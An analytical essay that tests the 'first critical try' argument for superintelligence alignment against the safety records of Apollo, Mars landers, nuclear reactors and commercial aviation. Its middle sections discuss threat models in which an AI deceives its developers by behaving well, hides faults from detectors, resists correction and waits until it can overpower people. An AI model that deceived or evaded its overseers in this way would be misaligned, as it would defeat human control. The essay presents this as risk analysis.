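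The first Saturn V flew almost perfectly in November 1967. On the second flight, in April 1968, each of the three stages had a separate failure. Engineers worked out the causes from the data, and the third Saturn V carried a crew. In a document on NASA's website, early planners had wondered whether 16 flights would be enough to prove a much smaller Saturn safe for astronauts.

Before astronauts went to the Moon, five of seven robotic Surveyor probes landed there safely between 1966 and 1968 and showed that the surface would bear a spacecraft's weight. The crewed flights were supposed to follow in a strict order, each building on the last: the main spacecraft in Earth orbit, then the lander in Earth orbit, then both farther from Earth, then both around the Moon, and finally the landing.

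Apollo 7 completed the first of these steps in October 1968. The lander was late, however, and waiting for it would have made a landing in 1969 unlikely. Low proposed sending Apollo 8 to orbit the Moon without one. American intelligence agencies also thought the Soviets might soon send a crew around the Moon, though Logsdon finds little direct evidence that this influenced the decision. Mueller warned of "grave risks to the program as a whole", but NASA went ahead and the flight succeeded that December. Apollo 9 tested the lander in Earth orbit in March 1969. In May, Apollo 10 flew one down to about 15 kilometres above the Moon and back up.

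That left Apollo 11 with the last 15 kilometres, the touchdown and the take-off to do for the first time. During the descent the guidance computer became overloaded and set off alarms. Controllers in Houston knew they could continue, partly because a similar alarm had caught them unprepared in a simulation earlier that month. After that simulation they had listed the alarms that were safe to ignore. NASA attempted seven landings and completed six.

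### What the tests missed

On 27 January 1967, the Apollo 1 crew, Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee, were rehearsing a countdown in a sealed capsule on top of an unfuelled rocket when a fire broke out and killed them in less than a minute. The capsule was full of pure oxygen, in which almost anything burns fiercely, and the crew could not open the hatch against the pressure inside.

Frank Borman, an astronaut on the investigating board, said that he would have entered the capsule that day without concern. People had thought the test was safe because the rocket had no fuel in it, but the board concluded that it had been "extremely hazardous". A careful sequence of tests is safe only if its planners can tell which tests are dangerous, and here they misjudged a routine one.

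Samuel Phillips, the programme's director, had given a more general warning in late 1965, when he told the company building the capsule that he was "definitely not satisfied" with its progress. Webb learned of this only after the fire, when a senator asked him about it. NASA redesigned the spacecraft, and no crew flew in an Apollo until 20 months after the fire.

The fault that caused the Apollo 13 accident went undetected through testing and several successful missions. Each oxygen tank had a heater with safety switches designed for the spacecraft's 28 volts, but the equipment at the launch site supplied 65, and no test had required the switches to open at that voltage. Shortly before the flight, technicians could not empty one tank in the normal way, so they left the heater on for hours to boil off the oxygen. The higher voltage probably welded the switches shut, and the heat ruined the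 insulation on the wires inside. On 13 April 1970, on the way to the Moon, those wires started a fire and the tank burst.

The crew survived by using the lander, which had its own engine, oxygen and power, as a lifeboat. Apollo 8 had carried no lander. If the same tank failure had happened on that flight, the crew would almost certainly have died, and people would now remember Low's idea as reckless.

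### One chance at Mars

Mars landers are a clearer example of a first attempt. Engineers can test a parachute in thin air and a heat shield in a furnace, but they can't reproduce Martian gravity, air and arrival speed together anywhere on Earth. Radio signals take minutes to reach Mars, so a lander has to complete its descent without help from Earth.

The table counts launches towards Mars and treats one as a success if the main spacecraft did its main job there.

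| Launched | Successes, all countries | Successes, United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–75 | 6 of 23 | 6 of 8 |
| 1988–99 | 2 of 9 | 2 of 5 |
| 2001–20 | 14 of 15 | 9 of 9 |

Several of the early Soviet probes returned some data before failing, so a more lenient count would raise the first figure. Two of the European successes since 2001 each lost a small lander.

A forecaster in 1976 would have given the next mission about a 26% chance of success based on all launches, or 75% based on American launches alone. Both estimates would have been too hopeful about the next period, in which NASA succeeded in two out of five missions while trying to build probes faster and more cheaply. The sample is small, but it doesn't support the idea that a planet poses a fixed difficulty that engineers steadily overcome.

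Steven Adler, in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mentions one of the five, Mars Polar Lander, as an apparent case of engineers failing to anticipate what they would meet at Mars. Engineers lost contact with the probe on 3 December 1999, and the investigators' best explanation is a fault in the lander itself. Its legs were folded for the journey and snapped open about 1,500 metres above the ground. The jolt could make sensors in the legs briefly register a touchdown. The software should have discarded any signal from that stage, but stored it instead. When the lander reached 40 metres and the software began checking for a touchdown, it would have read the stored signal and shut down the engines.

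Engineers knew that opening the legs could produce false signals. They had tested for this, but with the sensors wired incorrectly. After fixing the wiring, they repeated the touchdown part of the test but not the part in which the legs opened. Nobody can confirm the explanation because the designers had left out the equipment that would have sent data to Earth during the descent.

NASA had lost Mars Climate Orbiter ten weeks earlier, because one team's software recorded thruster firings in pound-force seconds and another team's treated the figures as newton-seconds. Neither loss involved an unknown fact about Mars or a gap in the theory of spaceflight.

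NASA could at least try again. It stored a similar lander, spent years looking for faults in it, and landed it safely in 2008 as Phoenix.

### The argument from space probes

Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, was reviewing a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that controlling a superintelligence, an AI better than every human at almost every mental task, would be like the hardest space missions, but harder.

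Yudkowsky and Soares make a version of the first-critical-try argument. They describe a gap between the time when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction and the time when it would succeed if it tried. All the testing happens before the gap, and the methods have to work after it. AI developers are like engineers whose lander has not yet entered the Martian atmosphere, except that NASA could pay for another lander if the first one failed. Yudkowsky and Soares add that rocket engineers have exact theory, whereas AI developers have "folk theories." Their example is Elon Musk's suggestion that an AI devoted to understanding the universe would keep people around because people are interesting. They point out that nobody knows how to give an AI that goal, and that an AI that had it might find more efficient ways to learn than keeping humans alive.

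The Mars record supports their point about testing. Competent people with excellent theory sent a lander to Mars with a fault that one more test on the ground would probably have revealed. But first attempts at Mars don't generally fail. The first American lander, Viking 1, worked in 1976, and Europe, India and the United Arab Emirates each succeeded with the first orbiter they sent. Those newcomers could study decades of other countries' failures. The second company to build a superintelligence could likewise learn from the first one's mistake, but only if people survive it.

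The point about theory is stronger, although engineers can sometimes manage without a theory. The F-1's engineers did because their test stand reproduced the conditions that mattered. AI developers would want a theory to judge whether tests on a weaker AI reproduce the conditions that will matter for a stronger one.

Yudkowsky does not think alignment is beyond human ability. In a 2022 essay hosted by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, he grants that none of the difficulties he lists would be impossible "if we had 100 years to solve it using unlimited retries". He thinks that if people had a textbook from a century in the future, with all the simple ideas that work in practice, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

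This large concession rules out the far end of Olah's scale and makes alignment sound like the steam engine without second chances. Yudkowsky adds that a time limit would be a terrible challenge by historical standards even with unlimited retries, and so would a single try even with unlimited time. Apollo had a deadline, but Kennedy had chosen it. In 1963 Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime science, urged Webb to drop the date, and NASA could have done so and lost only a race. Yudkowsky thinks one AI company cannot usefully make the same choice, because others will reach the same point a few years later. This is why he and Soares want a treaty.

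### Spare attempts and smaller steps

Adler finds the book persuasive on the whole but doesn't share its authors' certainty. He doesn't think certainty is necessary, since even a 1–2% chance of killing everyone would be an outlandish risk to accept. This argument justifies a lot of caution, but it doesn't show whether alignment is nearly hopeless or just hard.

He also considers whether engineers could give themselves a second attempt, for instance by detecting early that an AI has gone wrong and switching it off before it can escape. He worries that the detector would then have to work the first time. He still suspects that such a safeguard should add some safety, but he wouldn't want to rely on it when the stakes are so high.

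Apollo suggests that he is right to be torn. NASA required every crewed mission to have a way of aborting and returning safely. The escape rocket that would pull a capsule off a failing booster also had to work the first time a crew needed it, but engineers could test it separately, on small rockets with nobody aboard. Similarly, a detector for misbehaving AI could be tested on weaker models. Its job would be harder, however, because an AI, unlike a booster, might try to hide that something is wrong.

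Readers of the steam-vehicle essay replied that AI develops in small steps, and the same reply applies here. On this view, the final step across the gap is no bigger than the last 15 kilometres of Apollo 11's descent to the Moon.

Yudkowsky answers that some problems will not appear on the lower steps. One example is an AI that deliberately behaves better than it otherwise would in order to deceive its developers. If we have no idea how early this problem arises compared with the others, we might guess that it falls in the middle, so that about half of the problems will first appear only after an AI has begun deceiving its developers. That fraction is a guess made in ignorance and is unreliable, but it is worrying that any problems would first appear after deception begins. Developers could try to provoke the later problems early, but he says this would be enough only if they predicted all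 the dangerous ones, reproduced them in a weaker system, and found remedies that still work in a stronger one.

NASA's planners could list what each flight would add to the one before. AI developers usually find out what a new model can do only by training it and then testing it. They could compensate by taking smaller steps and spending longer on each, whereas NASA did roughly the opposite when it was in a hurry.

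Much then depends on how suddenly an AI becomes able to overpower people. If that ability arrives gradually, some misaligned AI will probably try too early and fail, and its developers will learn from a real attempt instead of a test. Yudkowsky expects a capable AI to give no sign of its aims until it is nearly certain to win. But an AI would have to judge its own chances well to wait that long, and it might well develop the goal of resisting its developers before it can do so.

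## Nuclear reactors: control with narrow margins

A nuclear reactor has a dangerous threshold, much like the gap that Yudkowsky and Soares describe for AI, but physicists know where the reactor's threshold is. An operator has minutes to correct a small mistake below the threshold, while above it the power can multiply many times before anyone can react. Engineers have nevertheless run power reactors for a combined total of about 20,000 years with only a handful of severe accidents.

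### How a chain reaction grows

When a neutron hits the nucleus of a uranium-235 atom, the nucleus can split, releasing heat and two or three new neutrons. Some of these escape or are absorbed by atoms that don't split, and the rest split more uranium. *Applications of Nuclear Physics* (2017) defines the multiplication factor, k, as the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous generation. At k = 0.99 the reaction dies away. At k = 1 it holds steady, and physicists call the reactor critical, which is how it normally runs. At k = 1.01 the number of neutrons doubles every 70 generations.

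How fast that is depends on how long a generation takes. If k is slightly above 1 and a generation takes l seconds, the reaction grows by a factor of e (about 2.72) in a time

T = l / (k − 1)

### Fermi's pile

In late 1942 a team led by the physicist Enrico Fermi built the first nuclear reactor, in a squash court at the University of Chicago. They called it a pile because it was a stack of graphite bricks with lumps of uranium and uranium oxide inside. Graphite slows neutrons, which makes them more likely to split uranium-235. A larger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface, so k rose as the team added layers.

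*Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) describes how Fermi's team avoided passing k = 1 by accident. Every night they left an indium foil near the centre of the pile, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. They then divided the square of the pile's effective radius by this activity. They knew from theory that the result would reach zero at the critical size.

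| Layers | Foil activity (counts per minute) | Radius squared ÷ activity |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 47 | 1,940 | 52 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |

Between the last two rows the ratio fell by about 5 per layer. At that rate it would reach zero around layer 56, and the team stopped at 57. Well before then they had put in strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, and they took these out once a day to check their progress. Any one strip could stop the reaction, but Fermi insisted on spares, according to *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor projects.

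The daily measurements mattered because the earlier calculations were off. The physicist Henry Smyth wrote in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account of the bomb project, that the pile became critical at three-quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required. Fermi concluded that earlier experiments had probably underestimated k by 0.003 or 0.004. With all the cadmium out, k was only 1.0006, so the error was at least five times the excess over 1. If the team had trusted their calculations and built the whole design before testing it, the pile would have been much more reactive than they expected.

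### The neutrons that arrive late

Almost all the neutrons from a fission are prompt, meaning they come out within about a trillionth of a second. In Fermi's pile, each one then spent roughly a thousandth of a second travelling through the graphite before an atom absorbed it. If every neutron had been prompt, the reaction would have grown by a factor of e every 0.001 / 0.0006 = 1.7 seconds, and by a factor of about four quadrillion in one minute.

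But about 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235 come out late. They come from fragments of the split atom, which have to decay first, and this takes 13 seconds on average. The average time per generation is therefore

0.9935 × 0.001 + 0.0065 × 13 ≈ 0.086 seconds

which is 86 times as long as for the prompt neutrons alone. Dividing by 0.0006 gives about 143 seconds. This simple average is a little too high, because the slowest neutrons count for less while the reaction is growing. Treating the fast and slow groups of late neutrons separately gives just under two minutes. Fermi reported about two minutes too. He also reported that the intensity doubled about every minute, which doesn't quite match, since growth by e in two minutes means doubling in 83 seconds. Both figures are approximate, and both leave plenty of time to push a strip of cadmium back in.

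The late neutrons help only while the reaction depends on them. At k = 1.0006, each generation of prompt neutrons produces 0.994 times as many prompt neutrons, so the reaction would die out without the late ones. Once k passes about 1.0065, a point physicists call prompt critical, the prompt neutrons can keep the reaction going by themselves. At k = 1.01, the reaction in Fermi's pile would have grown by a factor of e in about 0.3 seconds. In a modern water-cooled reactor, where neutrons last perhaps a fiftieth as long, the same growth would take a few thousandths of a second.

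The Chicago physicists measured the share of late neutrons in May 1942, seven months before they needed the figure. Smyth reports that they found 1.0% of neutrons were late, give or take 0.2%. He thought a pile with a k of 1.01 when all its controls were out would be easy to control, provided that each control rod changed k by only 0.002. The modern figure for late neutrons is 0.65%, so taking out all the rods would have put that pile past prompt critical. Fermi's pile used less than a tenth of the margin, so the error in the measurement did no harm.

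Physicists even experimented beyond the threshold. In early 1945 a team at Los Alamos dropped a piece of enriched uranium through a nearly critical assembly called the Dragon. For a moment the prompt neutrons alone sustained the reaction. Gravity then carried the piece out the other side, so nobody had to react in time to stop the reaction. *Critical Assemblies* (2021) credits the Dragon with an important role in checking the theory of such reactions.

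Late neutrons come from the way a few kinds of nucleus happen to decay, not from anything engineers designed. Without them, controlling a reactor might still have been possible, but it would have been far harder. Fermi reported that a control strip one centimetre out of position made the intensity grow by a factor of e in about four hours. With prompt neutrons alone, it would have taken less than three minutes. In some reactors, the reaction also weakens as the reactor heats up, which would have helped. Still, reactor control was partly due to a lucky fact of physics, much as people fighting smallpox were lucky that no animal carried it. Nobody has found a comparable fact about AI, and it is hard to say where to look for one, because physicists did not discover late neutrons by looking for a way to make reactors safe.

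### How Chernobyl crossed the margin

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 also had late neutrons. It was an RBMK, a Soviet type that was cheaper to build and more efficient than the pressurized water reactors common in the West. *Technological Momentum and System Failure*, a Bowdoin College course page, explains that the features that made it cheap and efficient also made it less safe. For instance, it had no containment structure.

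In a Western pressurized water reactor, the cooling water also slows the neutrons. If the water boils, fewer neutrons are slow enough to split uranium, and the reaction weakens. In an RBMK, graphite slows the neutrons, and the water's main effect is to absorb some of them. When the water turns to steam, it absorbs fewer neutrons, so k rises, producing more heat and more steam. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient, where "voids" are steam bubbles. Given the state of the fuel that night, losing all the water could have raised k by more than four times the margin to prompt critical.

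The staff were running a safety test to see whether a turbine coasting to a stop could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. A grid controller had asked them to keep supplying electricity, so the reactor ran at half power for most of a day and the night shift had to do the test.

Reduced power allowed xenon-135 to build up. Fission produces iodine, which turns into xenon over several hours, and xenon strongly absorbs neutrons. At steady power, neutrons destroy the xenon about as fast as it forms. When the power drops, the iodine already present keeps turning into xenon, but fewer neutrons destroy it. At 00:28 the power fell almost to zero, which *The Physics of Failure* attributes to operator error as well as xenon. The operators pulled out nearly all the control rods to compensate and got the power back to about 200 megawatts of heat, well below the 700 they had planned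 for the test. The rules required the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core, and later calculations estimated that there were about eight.

The test began at 01:23:04. The pumps slowed, more of the water boiled, and k began to rise. Thirty-six seconds later an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, which sent the rods back in. But each rod had a length of graphite below the part that absorbed neutrons, with a column of water beneath that. As the rods came down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core, and for the first few seconds the shutdown raised k there instead of lowering it. Nearly all the rods had been out, so they did this together. The power surged past ten times its normal maximum, and the reactor blew apart before the rods could go all the way in.

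Two workers died that night or the next morning, and 28 more people died of radiation sickness within months. According to Hackaday's *The Soviet RBMK Reactor* (2021), the world learned of the accident after radiation alarms went off at a Swedish power station.

This was preventable. Soviet engineers had noticed the effect of the graphite tips during tests at another RBMK in 1983 but had not corrected it. Soviet officials at first mostly blamed the operators, as people had when boilers burst, and an international review gave much more weight to the design only in 1992. After the accident, engineers modified the remaining RBMKs with richer fuel, extra absorbers and faster rods, which reduced the effect of losing the water from about four and a half times the prompt-critical margin to less than the margin itself.

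### Predicted accidents and observed ones

Reactor engineers can't wait for thousands of accidents to show how often they happen, so they calculate the rate. They list the failures that could start an accident, estimate how often each happens and how likely the backups are to fail too, and multiply. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and each of two backup pumps fails one time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, the core loses its cooling once in 10 million years. But if a flood or a shared fault also disables both pumps in one of every 1,000 pipe breaks, the risk is eleven times as high. Engineers can easily leave out a shared cause because they haven't thought of it.

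Norman Rasmussen's 1975 Reactor Safety Study for the US regulator estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. Four years later a core partly melted at Three Mile Island. American support for nuclear power fell from 70–80% in the early 1970s to below 40%, according to *Your Book Review*, an essay on Thomas Wellock's history of how regulators tried to measure the risk.

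The observed rate depends on what counts as an accident. These figures assume 20,000 reactor-years across the world.

| What is counted | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents at Three Mile Island (1979), Chernobyl (1986) and Fukushima (2011) | 3 | One per 6,700 reactor-years |
| Reactors whose cores those accidents damaged | 5 | One per 4,000 |
| The same, plus fuel melting at Fermi 1 (1966), Lucens (1969) and Saint-Laurent (1969 and 1980) | 9 | One per 2,200 |

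The rates are three to nine times the 1975 estimate. Fukushima counts once in estimates of how often disasters happen, since one tsunami knocked out the cooling of all three reactors, but three times in estimates of how often a core melts. People also disagree about whether to count the older accidents. These provide little evidence about a modern plant, but some evidence about how a new technology performs in its early decades, which is closer to what we want to know about AI.

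Whether the prediction failed also depends on how accidents are counted. At one accident per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of three or more by now would be about 8%. The chance of five or more would be 0.4%, but only if the accidents were independent, and three of those five had the same cause. The 1975 study looked at two American reactors, both very different from Chernobyl's. The United States has had one such accident since then in roughly 5,000 reactor-years, which would happen more than a fifth of the time if the estimate was right. So the record suggests, but doesn't prove, that the engineers were too optimistic. It can't test the much lower rates that designers claim for new reactors, because at one accident per million reactor-years, the world's 440 or so reactors would average one accident in over 2,000 years.

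Even at the higher rates, nuclear power has killed few people for the electricity it has produced. Our World in Data estimates about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour, against roughly 25 for coal, 18 for oil and 3 for gas. Most of the deaths from these fossil fuels come from air pollution. Estimates of the eventual cancer deaths from Chernobyl vary widely, but even a very high one, 60,000, divided by the roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours that reactors have generated, gives 0.6 deaths per terawatt-hour, still well below gas.

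This is a good record, and it would be misleading to cite only Chernobyl as evidence that engineers can't manage narrow margins. However, an average like this is reassuring only because the worst accident was limited. If one accident could kill everyone, the low death tolls of the others wouldn't be reassuring.

### The argument Yudkowsky and Soares draw

*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) summarises the book's comparison between nuclear reactors and AI. Reactions in a reactor amplify themselves, they can move faster than operators can respond, and the margin for error may be narrow. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same of an AI that works at computer speed and can improve itself or build its successor. They add complications, meaning interactions that make a system behave differently from how its operators are used to. Chernobyl had all of these at once.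 Xenon masked how reactive the core was, steam amplified the reaction, and the emergency shutdown button briefly sped the reaction up.

*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, part of the book's online supplement, uses Fermi as the contrast. His pile had no containment building and stood in the middle of a city, but it was safe because he knew what k was and where to stop. In the supplement's words, "Disaster was avoided by understanding, not by safety theater." The supplement concedes that Fermi could have been wrong, as the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb were in 1954. They assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would be inert, and the explosion was far larger than they had predicted.

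The supplement's claim that the pile's radioactivity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, a 16,000-fold increase, is doubtful. At Fermi's rate of a doubling every minute, the increase would have been about 270 million-fold. The supplement may treat his two-minute figure for growth by a factor of e as a doubling time. The argument doesn't depend on which rate is right.

Fermi's numbers support Yudkowsky and Soares on the main point, though less simply than they suggest. Fermi's team succeeded because they knew from theory what to measure each morning and at what value to stop, even though they had not predicted k accurately enough to build the pile from calculations alone. Adler points out that nobody knows where the equivalent threshold is for AI. Yudkowsky and Soares think this makes things worse, and one of their characters argues that if scientists can't agree where an explosion starts,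 people should stop adding bricks.

That is a good argument for caution, but it can't show that the line is close or that the margin beyond it is thin. The 0.65% margin in a reactor comes from the decay of particular atoms, and nothing about AI implies a similar number. Kraus objects that the authors never explain why they expect the gap to be a clean break. Without one, developers could use each generation of AI to help align the next. He also notes that nuclear weapons grew out of lethal explosives, whereas AI has so far grown out of comparatively harmless chat assistants.

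Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some differences favour AI. In *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, they write that people who really understood how to craft an AI could choose much about how it thinks, whereas nobody can choose the physics of a reactor. But they think nobody is close to understanding AI that well.

### Looking for k in AI

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a multiplication factor for AI, called the "recursive reproduction number". It passes the critical point when an improvement in an AI's research ability produces enough further progress to outweigh the growing difficulty of the research. On this view, runaway improvement can start at any level of intelligence if the feedback is strong enough. Calculating the number requires knowing how much a better AI researcher speeds up the next round of AI development, and existing evaluations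 don't show this. AI researchers therefore can't yet measure it the way reactor physicists used indium foil to measure k.

Estimates fall on both sides of the threshold for a runaway. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI automated AI research. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* found that allowing for a shortage of computing power cuts the estimated returns to about a third, which is below the threshold. It proposes experiments to settle the question, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that even full automation need not cause an explosion if ideas become harder to find or something else holds up the loop. Nobody should rely on such an estimate to decide when to stop,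 because a single assumption can move it across the threshold.

The time for each trip around the loop matters as much as it did in Chicago. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls it a neglected parameter, and finds that growth towards infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply. If each round of AI research makes the next one 10% more productive, productivity grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) in about five years when a round takes six months, and in about ten weeks when a round takes a week. Training runs, experiments and chip manufacturing slow the loop down, somewhat as delayed neutrons slow a reactor. But AI companies can shorten these delays and have strong commercial reasons to, whereas nobody can make a fission fragment decay sooner. The companies could also choose to keep the delays or lengthen them.

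AI developers could also add capability in small steps, as Fermi did when he built his pile. His steps were safe because after each one he could estimate roughly how many remained before the pile went critical. AI developers can't make that estimate, and even if they could measure the threshold for self-improvement, it wouldn't be enough to judge whether an AI was safe. An AI that sped up its successors' development only a little could still be dangerous if it was misaligned and already very capable, and a fast-improving one might be safe if its developers had aligned it well and its successors stayed aligned.

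## Commercial aviation: risk lowered accident by accident

Nuclear power has had so few severe accidents that nobody can say with much confidence how fast it is getting safer. Airlines have had far more and now make about 38 million flights a year, so statisticians can measure their progress. Over half a century the risk of dying on a flight fell almost fortyfold, probably in large part because people found out why aircraft crashed and made sure the causes were fixed.

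### Fifty years of falling risk

Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, divides the number of passengers killed by the number who boarded, which gives the chance that a randomly chosen passenger was killed. MIT News' *Study* summarises his 2024 paper with Jan Reig Torra, which counts accidents and deliberate attacks worldwide.

| Years | Boardings per death | Improvement on the previous row |
|---|---|---|
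| 1968–77 | 350,000 | |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 | 2.1 times |
| 1988–97 | 1.3 million | 1.7 times |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 2.1 times |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million | 2.9 times |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million | 1.7 times |

The risk has roughly halved every decade, a fall of about 7% a year. The last row covers only five years, including the pandemic.

*Airline Safety* (Barnett, 2019) explains that the length of a flight has almost nothing to do with its danger, so deaths per mile are a poor guide. Barnett used to prefer the risk of death on a randomly chosen flight, with each crash weighted by the share of its passengers who died, because a Boeing 737 hitting a mountain is equally bad news about safety whether it is full or a third full. But between 2008 and 2017, flights with deaths carried 62 passengers on average, compared with 102 for all flights, so weighting every flight equally overstated the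 risk to passengers.

The risk varies widely between countries. In the two safer of Barnett's three groups of countries, about one boarding in 80 million ended in death in 2018–22. In the remaining countries, the rate was 36.5 times that of the safest group, although it had also fallen by about half since the previous decade.

The newest figures look slightly worse, but they are weak evidence that flying has become more dangerous, because a single crash can greatly change a year's total. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, counted 387 deaths in 2025, when airlines carried nearly 5 billion passengers. That is 78 deaths per billion passengers, or one in 12.8 million, up from 65 per billion in 2024. One Air India crash killed 260 of the 387, including 19 people on the ground, according to Flight Safety Foundation. In 2023 the total was 72 (ICAO, 2025). At the 1968–77 death rate,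 5 billion boardings would have meant about 14,000 deaths.

Longer averages are mixed. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights over the past five years, compared with one per 3.5 million in 2012–16. But its fatality risk, which weights each accident by the share of people on board who died, averages 0.12 per million flights over both the past five years and the past ten. There are about six fatal accidents a year, so a pause in the trend would be hard to tell from bad luck.

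### From a crash to a changed aircraft

Before an airline can use a new design, a regulator has to certify it by checking the maker's calculations and tests against written rules. If an aircraft crashes, investigators recover the wreckage and the flight recorders and try to establish the cause. Under international rules, the purpose of the investigation is to prevent another accident, not to assign blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes. It is independent of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and so is free to criticise it.

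Like the Manchester boiler inspectors, the NTSB can only recommend changes, but the FAA can order them by issuing a directive that makes it illegal to fly an affected aircraft without the fix. Airlines also use lessons from accidents in training, and pilots regularly practise in simulators for failures that most of them will never face.

An industry that learns only from crashes misses the chance to learn from near misses before people die. On 1 December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood their clearance and their chart, descended too early and hit a ridge, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach without crashing. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the whole industry. NASA removes names from the reports,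 and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Pilots, controllers and others have sent in more than two million reports.

It is uncertain how much of the improvement came from learning from accidents. Barnett credits collision-avoidance equipment, training, and the work of the FAA and NTSB, but in his paper he measures the fall in risk and doesn't try to explain it. Jet engines and navigation also became far more reliable. Not every country investigates accidents well. IATA found that states had completed only 63% of the accident reports they owed for 2019–23, and only 19% in Africa, which also had the highest accident rate of any region. That fits the view that investigation saves lives, but poverty could explain both figures for Africa, since a poor country may lack money for investigators and for good runways.

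### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service on 2 May 1952. It cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners. The air at that height is too thin to breathe, so the cabin had to hold a pressure 8.25 pounds per square inch above that of the air outside, a difference about 50% greater than usual.

Each flight stretched the cabin's metal skin a little and then let it relax. Metal can crack after many such cycles even if each load is far below what would break it in one go, and engineers call this fatigue. Cracks tend to start where the shape of a part concentrates the stress. For an oval hole in a flat sheet, the stress at the tip is

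1 + 2√(a / r)

times the stress elsewhere, where a is half the hole's width and r is the radius of the curve at its tip. For a round hole, a and r are equal and the answer is 3. The Comet's cabin windows were 16.6 inches wide with corners of 3-inch radius, which gives about 4.3. That is only a rough guide, because the windows were not ovals and had reinforced edges, but it shows why tight corners are a bad idea.

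De Havilland tested the Comet's cabin to twice its working pressure, though the rules required only one and a third times. It believed that a cabin that passed this test would not fail from fatigue in normal use. The regulator and other experts agreed, according to the official inquiry, the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Civil Aircraft Accident* (1955). In the summer of 1953, with Comets already in service, the company also pressurised a test section about 16,000 times before it cracked at the corner of a window. This looked like an ample margin, because de Havilland expected a Comet to make only 10,000 flights.

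The test had a hidden flaw, which FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* explains. The company had used the same section for the earlier test at double pressure, which permanently stretched the metal at the window corners and made it more resistant to fatigue. No Comet that carried passengers had been through that overload, so the later test was too easy to pass.

On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near the island of Elba, killing 35 people. The airline stopped flying Comets, and a committee listed everything that might have gone wrong. It thought fire was the most likely cause. It also considered fatigue in the wings but had no reason to suspect the cabin, partly because of the 1953 test. Little wreckage had come up from the sea, so the engineers modified the aircraft to cover, in the regulator's words, "every possibility that imagination has suggested". Flights resumed on 23 March. On 8 April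 another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21, and the government withdrew permission for any Comet to fly.

Investigators at Farnborough, the government's aircraft research centre, then put a whole Comet in a tank of water, with its wings sticking out through rubber seals. They pumped more water into the cabin to imitate one flight after another, and bent the wings with jacks to imitate gusts. They used water, as boiler inspectors do, because a cabin filled with compressed air would have burst with the force of a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence. The rig could reproduce the wear of a three-hour flight in five minutes, according to Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter*.

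The aircraft had already made 1,230 flights, and after 1,830 more simulated flights in the tank, the cabin split at the corner of a window. Algae from the water had stained part of the crack, so the crack must have been growing for several cycles before the cabin split. Strain gauges showed that the stress near the window corners was much higher than the designers had believed. The result also helped the Navy decide where to search, and the searchers soon recovered a piece of the Elba aircraft's roof with fatigue cracks at another squarish window.

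The Elba aircraft had made 1,290 flights and the Naples one 900. Both had failed much sooner than the one tested in the tank, but the inquiry did not see this as a problem, because cabins built to the same drawings could differ ninefold in how many cycles they lasted. A single test therefore could not show how long the weakest would last.

Later Comets had oval windows. From 1956, British rules required manufacturers to run a fatigue test on a complete cabin that had not been used for strength tests. Boeing and others adopted "fail-safe" design, in which the remaining parts can carry the load if one part cracks. Fatigue still caused crashes. After a Boeing 707 lost part of its tail in 1977, engineers learned that a backup part offers little protection if nobody finds the first crack. Manufacturers now have to show that an aircraft can fly safely with a crack long enough for inspectors to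 find it.

### Fitting the cockpit to the pilot

Investigators can also misread a cause when nothing on the aircraft has failed. During the Second World War, American pilots kept landing safely and then raising the wheels instead of the flaps, dropping the aircraft on its belly. The Army blamed pilot error. Alphonse Chapanis, a psychologist, noticed that this happened in aircraft such as the B-17 bomber, where the two controls looked the same and sat side by side, but not in a transport aircraft where they were apart. To remedy this, he put a small rubber wheel on the wheel control and a wedge on the flap control. American rules still require a wheel-shaped knob on the wheel control and a flap-shaped knob on the flap control.

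In 1947 Paul Fitts and Richard Jones, psychologists working for the Army Air Forces, published two studies that made the same point with more evidence. They asked pilots to describe mistakes they had made or seen, and collected 460 involving controls and 270 involving instruments. In half of the control errors, the pilot used one control in place of another. A common instrument error was misreading an altimeter with several pointers by a thousand feet or more. Fitts and Jones concluded that better-designed equipment could prevent many accidents blamed on pilots. Their sample left out pilots who had died from their mistakes, so it can't show what share of crashes each error caused. But it does show that competent pilots repeatedly made the same few errors, which is hard to explain as individual carelessness.

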